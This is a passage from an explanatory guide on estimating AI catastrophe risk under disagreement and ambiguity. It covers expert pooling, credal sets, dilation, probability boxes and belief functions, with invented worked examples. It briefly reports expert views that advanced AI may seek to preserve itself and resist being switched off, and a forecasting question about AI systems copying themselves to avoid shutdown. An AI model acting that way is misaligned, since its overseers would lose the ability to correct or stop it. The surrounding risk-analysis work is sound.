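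Critics objected that the arithmetic mean is the right figure for a single decision. Suppose a government considers expert 1's 0.1% and expert 2's 20% equally likely to be right. The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that prevents it costs $50 billion. The expected loss is 10.05% of $1 trillion, or $100.5 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the government instead used 1.56%, the geometric mean of the experts' odds converted back to a probability, it would put the expected loss at $15.6 billion and reject the safeguard. The geometric mean would be better if both experts were roughly guessing one number that probably lies between their estimates.

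Froolow's argument is stronger on the value of further research. Finding out which expert was right before buying the safeguard would save the government $50 billion if the risk turned out to be 0.1%. The average alone doesn't show that this information would be worth paying for.

The other main objection was that the calculation varied the probabilities but not Carlsmith's structure, and other structures can give much higher answers. Froolow acknowledged this limit, having found only one published structure with probabilities to work from. A shortened version with four steps gave almost the same headline estimate, but it was still a chain. If an analyst gave 80% of the weight to the chain and 20% to a different structure that implied a 40% risk, the combined estimate would be 9.3%.

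### Opposed camps

Some disagreements are so wide that any average is hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Their average is about 50%, which neither of them would accept. Logarithmic pooling would instead give zero if LeCun meant exactly zero.

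To find out what explains such differences, Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. People who hold the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Those who hold the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table shows average agreement with four of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

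| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most on whether people can turn AI systems off and whether the risks are overstated. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many who consider the risks overstated therefore still take them seriously.

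These results are tentative. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. The clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together. They don't prove that the experts form two separate groups, because the same pattern would appear if the experts' views were spread evenly between relaxed and very worried.

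Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Learning about this research may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about it. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

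The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion could bring two camps closer together in their views on AI risk. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven AI experts who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

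The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The groups also largely agree that powerful AI is coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But their median forecasts for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

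The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the participants' estimates, or roughly one percentage point.

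The average of the two final medians is 10.06%, almost the same as for the invented experts. This figure depends heavily on who took part. If the institute had recruited 16 sceptics and six concerned experts, and everyone had given their group's median, the average would have been 5.5%. The study was designed to have equal numbers in each camp, so the even split isn't evidence that both camps are equally likely to be right.

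In a case like this, an analyst should report the two groups' estimates, 0.12% and 20%, separately, along with the size of each group, how its members were chosen and the main reasons they gave. A reader who has to make a single decision can then choose weights for the two groups. Someone who gives the concerned group a one-in-four chance of being right would use 5.1%.

Reporting a separate figure for each group is better than reporting one combined figure when few answers lie between the groups, discussion has failed to bring them closer, and each group has its own explanation. Separate figures are misleading when the answers are spread evenly, because an analyst can split any set of answers at the middle and treat the halves as separate groups. The collaboration can't show how common such a divide is among experts in general, since the institute chose people who disagreed strongly.

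People who split into two camps on one question may give similar answers to another. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. An average of 35% would describe both groups fairly well.

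## Second-order distributions and sets of probabilities

If one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, an analyst may have no good reason to choose either figure or any figure in between. This situation, in which the evidence doesn't favor any single probability, is called ambiguity. The two main ways to represent it are second-order distributions and sets of probabilities, also called credal sets. A second-order distribution assigns a weight to each possible probability. A credal set contains every probability assignment consistent with the evidence and doesn't weight any of them above another.

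### Weights on possible probabilities

Suppose the experts' figures are risks per decade, the true risk is the same in every decade, and the analyst gives each figure equal weight. The probability of a catastrophe in the next decade is then the average of the figures, 10.05%, as in linear pooling.

For a single bet on the next decade, the distribution has the same effect as a fixed risk of 10.05%, but the two differ once evidence comes in. A decade without a catastrophe had a probability of 99.9% under the low figure and 80% under the high one, so after such a decade the weights move to 55.5% and 44.5%, and the average falls to 8.95%. An analyst who was sure that the risk was 10.05% per decade would still estimate it at 10.05%.

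They also differ over longer periods. Over a century, a fixed 10.05% per decade adds up to a 65% chance of catastrophe. The distribution gives only 45%, because half its weight is on a world where the risk stays tiny for all ten decades. An analyst who publishes only the 10.05% therefore leaves out information that readers need to plan beyond the first decade.

The spread also determines how much research is worth. If the government considering a $50 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion catastrophe could first find out which expert was right, it would buy the safeguard if the risk was 20% and otherwise accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Its average cost would be $25.5 billion instead of $50 billion, so the information is worth up to $24.5 billion, whereas it would be worth nothing if the risk were already known to be 10.05%.

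Analysts often spread the weight over a continuous range of probabilities, commonly using a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, give an average of a / (a + b), which becomes a / (a + b + n) after n periods without the event. If each period is a decade, a = 1 and b = 9 give an average that falls from 10% to 9.1% after one decade without the event. With a = 10 and b = 90, the average falls only to 9.9%, because these parameters are equivalent to having already seen ten times as much data.

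All this depends on the weights, and spreading them evenly is still a choice, even for an analyst with no evidence. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that weights spread evenly over a quantity are uneven over its inverse. Suppose an analyst knows only that a yearly risk is between 0.1% and 10%. Even weights over that range give an average risk of 5.05%. But the analyst could equally describe the same range as "1 in N", with N between 10 and 1,000. Even weights over N give an average risk of 0.47%, about eleven times lower.

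### Leaving out the weights

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories in which a set of probabilities represents what someone believes. In the invented example with three background scenarios, suppose the analyst can't defend a scenario weight of exactly 20% for fast progress with weak safeguards, but can rule out anything below 5% or above 40%. The weight on fast progress with strong safeguards stays at 30%, and slow progress takes up the difference. If w is the uncertain weight and r is the conditional risk under weak safeguards, the total is

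(0.7 − w) × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + w × r.

The analyst may also doubt the 10% conditional risk.

| Weight on weak safeguards (invented) | Conditional risk there | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| 5% to 40% | 10% | 0.87% | 4.33% |
| 5% to 40% | 2% to 30% | 0.47% | 12.3% |

The lowest and highest values are the lower and upper probabilities of the catastrophe. They also determine the bounds on the probability of no catastrophe, since the upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of its opposite. In the second row, for example, the chance of no catastrophe is at least 95.67%.

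A set contains more information than these bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that a range for each event leaves out how the events are related. Here the weight on slow progress runs from 30% to 65%, and the weight on weak safeguards from 5% to 40%. Someone who saw only those two ranges might combine 65% with 40%, although the two weights add to 70% in every member of the set.

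Links between inputs can also shrink the range. In the last row of the table, any weight can go with any conditional risk. Suppose there are only two schools of thought. One gives weak safeguards a 5% chance and a conditional risk of 30%, because it expects governments to tolerate them only in a crisis. The other gives them a 40% chance and a conditional risk of 2%, because it expects them to be common and mostly harmless. Their total risk estimates are 1.9% and 1.1%, so the range from 0.47% to 12.3% would greatly exaggerate their disagreement.

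A set can also keep a judgement that is lost in averaging. In the pooling example, both experts considered two threat pathways independent, but averaging their probabilities made the pathways dependent. A set that contains only the two experts' probabilities keeps the pathways independent, and the chance that both occur is 0.01% according to one expert and 16% according to the other. Levi thought a set should also contain every weighted average of its members, which would make the pathways dependent again.

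### Updating every member

When evidence arrives, the standard rule is to update each member of the set separately by conditional probability. If P is the set and E is the evidence, the new set of values for an event X is

P(X | E) = {p(X | E) : p is in P and p(E) > 0}.

Suppose a warning sign appears, such as a developer releasing an AI system after it fails the developer's own safety test, and that sign is four times as likely under fast progress with weak safeguards as in either of the other scenarios. Updating on it multiplies each member's odds for weak safeguards by four, so a weight of w becomes 4w / (1 + 3w). A weight of 5% rises to 17% and a weight of 40% rises to 73%, which widens the range from 35 percentage points to about 55. If the conditional risks keep their original values, the range for total risk moves from 0.87–4.33% to 2.1–7.4%.

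The evidence is informative because it raises the probability of weak safeguards under every distribution in the set. The range widens because the same change in odds moves a probability further when it is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. More signs of the same strength, if they are independent within each scenario, eventually narrow the range.

| Warning signs seen (invented) | Weight on weak safeguards |
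|---|---|
| None | 5% to 40% |
| One | 17% to 73% |
| Two | 46% to 91% |
| Three | 77% to 98% |

The rule gives no extra weight to members that predicted the evidence well. Suppose the sign has an 80% chance of appearing under weak safeguards and a 20% chance otherwise. The member that started with 5% on weak safeguards gave the sign a 23% chance, and the member that started with 40% gave it 44%. A second-order distribution that started with equal weights on these two members would put 66% on the second after the sign appeared, while the set keeps both members unweighted. Some theorists have suggested removing members that made the evidence extremely improbable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has worked out the details.

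If a set of probabilities is wide enough, no amount of evidence will narrow it. An analyst who allows any weight from 0% to 100% will still have that range after a thousand warning signs, because the evidence leaves 0% and 100% unchanged and the weights in between still fill the gap. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that evidence can still narrow sets that are close to complete ignorance. A range of 1% to 99% becomes 91% to almost 100% after five signs. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of sets. In practice, analysts should exclude values nobody would defend, because including 0% and 100% to be safe prevents them from learning from the evidence.

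### When any news widens the range

In the warning-sign example, if the sign had been absent, the range for weak safeguards would have narrowed to between 1% and 14%, using the 80% and 20% figures. In some cases, however, the range widens whatever the analyst learns. This is called dilation.

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a developer has weak safeguards at exactly 50%, and the developer is about to publish either many incident reports or few. In a candid industry, developers with weak safeguards publish many reports and those with strong safeguards publish few. In a secretive industry, the pattern reverses because only careful developers look for incidents and admit to them. The analyst puts the probability that the industry is candid anywhere between 20% and 80%, and treats this as independent of the quality of this developer's safeguards.

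If the developer publishes many reports, the probability that its safeguards are weak equals the probability that the industry is candid, which ranges from 20% to 80%. If it publishes few, the probability of weak safeguards is one minus the probability that the industry is candid, which also ranges from 20% to 80%. Either observation therefore replaces the analyst's exact initial probability with a wide range.

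The philosopher Roger White considers this a serious objection to sets of probabilities. In his own example, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't tell which side is heads. If the coin lands with the claim face up, your probability of heads goes from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. The same happens if the denial lands face up. White argues that if you know your range will be that wide whatever you see, it should be that wide already.

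The reply is that the two outcomes leave the analyst with the same range but different sets. If a member of the set gives the industry an 80% chance of being candid, its probability of weak safeguards becomes 80% after many reports and 20% after few, which averages 50%. For a member that gives candour a 20% chance, these figures are reversed. Each member is consistent, but they differ on which outcome is evidence of weak safeguards. In practice, the wide range shows that the analyst can't interpret the reports until somebody studies how candid the industry is. If that study narrowed the chance of candour to between 75% and 80%, the chance of weak safeguards after many reports would also be between 75% and 80%.

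Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a bet pays $110 if the developer's safeguards are weak and loses $90 if they are strong. If the probability that they are weak is 50%, the bet is worth $10 on average. After reading the reports, someone who judges bets by the worst member of the set would expect to lose $50 and refuse it. Before reading them, such a person would therefore do better by their own standards to pay a few dollars not to see the reports until after betting.

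### Must a probability be a single number?

Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could have a set of probabilities. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that judgement cannot put a number on every probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. Levi and the philosopher James Joyce go further and say that an exact number can be the wrong response to the evidence. They blame poor evidence rather than bad calculation, since a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have no better basis for a number.

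Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might also say 50%, but only because of symmetry. A set of probabilities can represent the difference by containing only 50% for the tested coin and everything from 0% to 100% for the other. Defenders of single numbers reply that their approach also captures the difference, because the estimate for the untested coin will change much more after a few tosses, as in the two beta distributions.

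That reply explains learning but not why somebody would rather bet on the tested coin. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising their expected winnings, the first choice would mean they thought red more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, and neither does a second-order distribution that someone averages before betting. A set of probabilities for blue ranging from zero to two-thirds can explain both choices if the person dislikes ambiguity. Whether that dislike is rational is a separate question, since it may come from a habit of suspecting that anyone offering a bet has fixed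 the odds.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that rational people must have exact probabilities because sets give no acceptable guidance about choices. His argument uses two bets on a claim such as rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

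Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is foolish. Anyone with a single probability of rain will want at least one of them, because bet A is attractive below 60% and bet B is attractive above 40%. But if someone's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly good, and many proposed rules would let this person refuse each one in turn.

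Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but evidence too vague to support an exact probability is also too vague to support exact betting odds. Refusing bet A could narrow the range to between 60% and 80%, but by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. Or the person could plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, bet B has the same possible gains and losses whether or not they refused bet A, so the refusal gives them no reason to choose differently.

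In his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts one exception to his argument, a person who always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value and knows they will do so again. This person can see that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B and win $5, and that if they refuse A, they will refuse B too. But their rule sometimes requires paying to avoid information, as in the incident-report example.

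Other critics reject his standard. Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) even treats the complexity of people's intuitions about choices over time as evidence for sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lack of a good decision rule wouldn't prove the beliefs themselves mistaken.

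Elga's bets illustrate a real danger, though an analyst doesn't have to settle what a perfectly rational gambler would believe. Suppose one safety measure saves $15 billion if AI progress is slow and costs $10 billion if it is fast, and another does the reverse. A regulator with a wide range of probabilities for fast progress could reject each measure as unproven, although together they would save $5 billion in either case. A regulator that uses a set of probabilities should therefore compare packages of measures.

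Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises another objection to sets, which is that evidence that can't justify a probability of exactly 20% can't justify a range of exactly 5% to 40% either. A range of 4% to 41% seems just as reasonable and would change the total from 0.87–4.33% to 0.77–4.43%. The natural remedy is to give less weight to values near the ends, but a set with weights is a second-order distribution. Carr instead proposes that people can have an exact probability while being unsure whether it is the one their evidence supports.

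Carr is right that the ends of a range are judgements. They can still be easier to defend than a full set of weights, because the analyst only has to say which values are unreasonable, and can check whether moving the ends slightly would change the conclusion. Carr also accepts that her view doesn't tell anyone which exact probability to adopt when the evidence is this poor, so an analyst who took her advice would still need a number to publish.

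### Ranges held with different confidence

A single range may be too crude even if the analyst can't justify numerical weights for the values in it. The analyst in the invented example might think that a weight of 20% on weak safeguards is much more credible than 40%, but be unable to quantify the difference. In a theory by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, each probability distribution in a set has a reliability rating, and people make choices using only the distributions they consider reliable enough.

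The economist Brian Hill's theory of graded confidence, which he set out in *Confidence and decision* (2013), uses a series of ranges, each inside the next. The wider the range, the more confidently someone holds it. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill have applied the idea to climate assessments, which often report probabilities together with a level of confidence. For the invented catastrophe, it might look like this:

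| Confidence (invented) | Weight on weak safeguards | Conditional risk there | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% to 25% | 10% | 1.9% to 2.8% |
| Medium | 5% to 40% | 10% | 0.87% to 4.33% |
| High | 5% to 40% | 2% to 30% | 0.47% to 12.3% |

The confidence levels here only rank the ranges. They show that the analyst would readily give up the claim that the risk is below 2.8% but would hold on to the claim that it is below 12.3%. "High" doesn't mean a 90% chance that the true risk is between 0.47% and 12.3%. If the analyst could justify that figure, and similar ones for the other rows, they would nearly have a second-order distribution. In Hill's approach, people rely on more confident claims when more is at stake, so a company choosing between two cheap tests might use the narrow range, while a government deciding whether to license a dangerous AI system would use a wide one.

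Unexplained confidence labels can hide differences in evidence. Two analysts may both write "medium confidence" when one has three independent sources and the other has a hunch. It helps to say which evidence would have to be wrong for the true value to lie outside each range.

### Choosing a form

The choice between a second-order distribution and a set of probabilities depends on what the analyst knows about the values in the range. A second-order distribution is suitable when the analyst has some basis for weighting those values. If 40 of 1,000 recorded phishing attempts succeeded, the analyst can calculate how much more credible a success rate of 4% is than one of 6%, as long as future attempts resemble past ones. The analyst can also have a basis for weighting experts if they have answered enough similar questions to show who is more accurate.

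A set suits inputs for which the analyst has only bounds, such as a scenario weight that colleagues agree is between 5% and 40% but for no shared reason. It also suits rival risk models when there is no evidence about which is better. If one model gives 0.1% a year and the other 2%, the set can contain just those two values. Including the values in between would imply that the true risk might be 1%, which neither model supports. The analyst may still want to include them if both models could be partly right.

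Many estimates need both forms. The analyst could use a distribution for the success rate of phishing within each risk model, and a set for the choice between risk models. Each risk model produces its own average, and the analyst reports the averages side by side. If the analyst instead combined the averages using invented weights, readers couldn't separate the well-supported part of the estimate from the part that is mostly guesswork.

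Sets also make it harder to reward accuracy. With an ordinary probability, a rule such as the Brier score gives people their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Mathematicians have proved that no rule with a single-number score can do this for sets in general, so analysts cannot as easily discourage experts from giving ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

An expert's stated range has to be interpreted before it can be represented as a distribution or a set of probabilities. Suppose an expert says that a risk is between 1% and 20%, with a best guess of 3%. The expert may mean that values near 3% are more credible, that no value in the range is more credible than another, or that they have a definite opinion but can't put an exact figure on it. Some experts are instead reporting what their colleagues think.

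Turning such an answer into a distribution adds information that the expert didn't give. A uniform distribution from 1% to 20% has an average of 10.5%, while a triangular distribution over the same range that peaks at 3% has an average of 8%. The formula used earlier for the average damage from an attack, which counts the best guess four times, gives 5.5%. Treating the answer as a set avoids choosing among these, but it ignores the best guess. Lyon (2017) combines ranges with a best guess in one theory and presents evidence that this can improve pooled estimates, though how to interpret the combination is still an open question.

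The analyst can ask the expert, for example, whether they would be more surprised to learn that the risk was 15% than that it was 5%, and by how much. If the expert can answer and give reasons, the analyst has the start of a distribution over probabilities. Some experts can't answer but can explain why the risk must be above 1% and below 20%, which gives the analyst a set of probabilities instead.

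## Probability bounds and belief functions

An analyst can have a good estimate for every input of a risk model without knowing how the inputs depend on one another or how much risk comes from unmodelled possibilities. Analysts often assume that the inputs are independent and that the unmodelled possibilities are harmless. With probability bounds and belief functions, they can calculate risk without these assumptions, though the result is a range instead of a single number.

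### Unknown dependence

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Sometimes an analyst has only the unconditional probability of each step, for example because a different specialist assessed each one. Suppose these are 90%, 80% and 70% for a three-step pathway. If the steps are independent, the probability that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%.

Without independence, the analyst can still work out limits. For two events, A and B, the probability that both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. It also equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), and P(A or B) is at most 1. Therefore

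max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The probability that n events all occur is at least the sum of their probabilities minus n − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest of their probabilities. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about the dependence between the events, as Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues recount in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). Suppose a pathway requires three steps with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, so that they fail to happen with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. If these failures never coincide, the probability of at least one is 60%, which leaves 40% for the whole pathway. If they overlap as much as possible, the pathway has a probability of 70%.

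For alternative pathways, the Fréchet bounds are the limits given earlier, with the sum as the upper limit because the overlap between events can't be negative:

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

Two pathways with probabilities of 3% and 2% therefore have a combined probability between 3% and 5%. Independence gives 4.94%.

Dependence matters much more in the chain of likely steps, where the range is 30 percentage points wide, than in the sum of rare pathways, where it is two points wide. The relative ranges are similar, with the upper bound about 1.7 times the lower bound in both cases. But assuming independence can understate the chain's probability by almost 20 points and the sum's by only 0.06 points. The relative error can be much larger in a chain of unlikely steps. Three steps with probabilities of 10% each have a joint probability of 0.1% if they are independent,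 but 10% if they always occur together.

Knowing only the direction of the dependence is enough to narrow the range. If no step makes the later ones less likely, the chain's probability is between 50.4% and 70%. That assumption is often reasonable for attacks that use the same AI system at every step. Ferson and colleagues describe a similar problem in engineering, where one fire or flood can disable several components at once, and such common causes often contribute more to the risk than separate random failures.

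In the invented example, misuse and uncontrolled behaviour had probabilities of 6% and 5% under fast progress and weak safeguards. Without assumptions about how much they overlap in any background scenario, the total risk is between 1.38% and 2.55%. The analyst's 2.35% depends on a judgement that the two occur together 1% of the time under weak safeguards and almost never otherwise.

The same formulas work when the inputs are ranges. If each step in the chain could be five points higher or lower, the probability of the whole chain is between 25% and 75%. But a formula that contains the same uncertain input twice can produce a range that is too wide. For example, if two independent pathways have probabilities a of 20–40% and b of 30–50%, calculating a + b − ab with the extreme values for each term chosen separately gives 30% to 84%. This range is too wide because the calculation uses two different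 values of a at once. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) gives the correct range of 44% to 70%.

### Probability boxes

Bounds can also describe a quantity such as yearly damage. Its cumulative distribution F(x) is the probability that the damage is x or less. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper curve with the true distribution somewhere between them:

F_lower(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_upper(x) for every x.

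*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains how to build probability boxes from limited information. Suppose an expert says that a type of attack causes between $0.1 million and $20 million of damage a year. If we know only this minimum and maximum, the probability that annual damage exceeds $10 million could be anything from 0% to 100%. Many analysts would assume a uniform distribution over the range, but Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, object that this treats ignorance about how likely the values are as a claim that they are equally likely.

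Now suppose the expert adds that the most likely value is $1 million. If the distribution has a single peak there, higher values can't become more likely again further up. The worst case spreads all the probability evenly between $1 million and $20 million, and the best case spreads it evenly between $0.1 million and $1 million. With minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b, the curves are:

- F_upper(x) = (x − a) / (m − a) from a to m, and 1 above m
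- F_lower(x) = 0 from a to m, and (x − m) / (b − m) from m to b

The probability that damage exceeds $10 million is therefore at most 1 − 9/19, or 53%.

Analysts usually choose one curve inside the box instead of keeping the whole box. A PERT curve is a beta distribution stretched over the expert's range, and its mean gives the most likely value four times the weight of each endpoint. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line. The table shows how much the choice of curve affects the result.

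| What the analyst assumes | Chance that damage exceeds $10 million | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| PERT curve | about 5% | $4.0 million |
| Triangular curve | 26% | $7.0 million |
| Any single-peaked curve | 0% to 53% | $0.55 million to $10.5 million |
| Only the minimum and maximum | 0% to 100% | $0.1 million to $20 million |

The expert's three numbers are consistent with both 5% and 26%, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve. According to *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, both curves can differ significantly from other distributions with the same range and most likely value. It also finds that distributions based on the median tend to fit better, which is a reason to ask experts for the value that damage is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Both curves also assume a single peak, which the three numbers don't imply,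 since an attack might usually cause either a small loss or a very large one.

In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues fitted beta curves for probabilities and PERT curves for quantities, partly because both are flexible and exclude impossible values. They adjusted the ends of each PERT curve to match the expert's stated confidence, so the shape of the curve also affected how far the extremes extended. They warn that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values and not the full variation between attacks, so the method probably understates risks with rare, enormous losses. Replacing the curves with p-boxes would not fix this, because a p-box built from too narrow a range also leaves out the largest losses.

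More information about the quantity narrows the box. If reliable records showed that average damage was $4 million, the probability of exceeding $10 million could be at most

(4 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 39%,

because any higher probability would push the average above $4 million, even if every other attack caused the minimum damage.

Analysts can add and multiply p-boxes without assuming independence. If two kinds of attack each have a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage, the chance that their total exceeds $2 billion is at most 20%, since at least one would have to exceed $1 billion. The resulting box is certain to contain the true answer if the input boxes contain the true distributions and the formula is right. P-boxes therefore protect against a badly chosen distribution, but the result can still be wrong if the risk model leaves out an important cause.

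### When the dependence can be estimated

Bounds are unnecessarily wide if there is good evidence about how the inputs are related. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If F and G are the cumulative distributions of two quantities, X and Y, then

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where C is the copula. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = u × v, and the extreme cases are the Fréchet bounds, min(u, v) and max(0, u + v − 1). An analyst with thousands of records of attempted attacks could choose a copula that reproduces how often large ransoms and long shutdowns occur together.

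A correlation alone doesn't determine the copula. Ferson and colleagues give an example of two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is 6.4%. With a correlation of 0.2, one formula gives 10.1% and the Frank copula gives 7.0%, because correlation is defined differently in each. A guessed correlation can also produce an impossible probability. In the first formula, the correlation between these two events can't be below −0.339, and entering −1 gives a probability of −12.4%.

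Murray and colleagues left copulas out of SaferAI's first risk models for simplicity. They suggest representing a known common cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a separate part of the network, and using copulas when events seem related but the cause is unclear. Without data, choosing a copula is another judgement about the risk model's structure.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Fréchet bounds help with events the analyst has listed. The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed a theory that also covers evidence too vague to distinguish between possibilities. In an ordinary distribution, each unit of probability belongs to one outcome. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an analyst can assign it to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. The amount assigned to a set A is its mass, m(A), and the masses add up to 100%. For any event B,

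belief(B) = the total mass of all sets that lie entirely inside B,

plausibility(B) = the total mass of all sets that overlap B.

Belief in an event counts only the evidence that implies the event, while plausibility also counts evidence that is merely compatible with it. The plausibility of an event equals one minus the belief that it does not occur.

Suppose two equally reliable reports estimate the loss from an attack, one at $1 million to $3 million and the other at $2 million to $4 million. Each range gets a mass of 50%. The belief that the loss was $3 million or less is 50%, because only the first report implies it, but the plausibility is 100%. Calculating belief and plausibility for every loss threshold gives the lower and upper curves of a p-box.

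The p-box contains less information than the masses. Ranges of $1–4 million and $2–3 million, with a mass of 50% each, would produce the same box. But this second pair gives a belief of 50% that the loss was between $2 million and $3 million, while the original pair gives zero. An analyst who may later need the belief for a particular range should keep the masses.

### The residual scenario

Belief functions are useful for the residual scenario because the analyst doesn't have to decide how dangerous it is. Suppose the analyst in the invented example leaves 10% uncommitted for worlds that none of the named background scenarios describes, and scales the 2.35% risk to the other 90%. The masses are then:

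| Set of outcomes (invented) | Calculation | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.9 × 2.35% | 2.1% |
| No catastrophe | 0.9 × 97.65% | 87.9% |
| Either one | residual scenario | 10.0% |

The belief in catastrophe is 2.1%, and its plausibility is 2.1% + 10% = 12.1%. An ordinary set of probabilities in which the residual's conditional risk ranges from 0% to 100% would give the same bounds. The masses have the advantage of showing how much of the range comes from the residual.

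In this case, the entire range between belief and plausibility equals the residual's weight, so studying the named scenarios more closely can't narrow the range. Even if the analyst proved that all the named scenarios were harmless, the plausibility of catastrophe would still be 10%.

Dropping the residual and returning to 2.35% would mean assuming that the unmodelled worlds are exactly as dangerous as the average modelled one. The residual may also deserve more weight for AI than for most engineered systems. According to Jackson and colleagues, classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits AI systems poorly because people use them in open-ended settings.

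Judgement can narrow the range if the analyst can say something about the residual's contents. Suppose four of its ten points are worlds where war has destroyed the chip factories, and the analyst can defend a conditional risk of at most 1% there. Another three points are worlds where the breakthrough comes in early 2031, with a risk of at most 10%. The remaining three points stay uncommitted. The plausibility of catastrophe becomes

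2.1% + 0.04% + 0.3% + 3% = 5.5%,

while the belief remains 2.1%.

A quicker but riskier approach is to assume that the whole residual is no more dangerous than the worst named scenario. With a 10% limit on its conditional risk, the plausibility would fall to 3.1%. That limit would be reasonable for scenarios the analyst left out because they seemed minor. It is much harder to justify for scenarios nobody thought of, since people may be unprepared for an unfamiliar danger.

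### Merging experts who conflict

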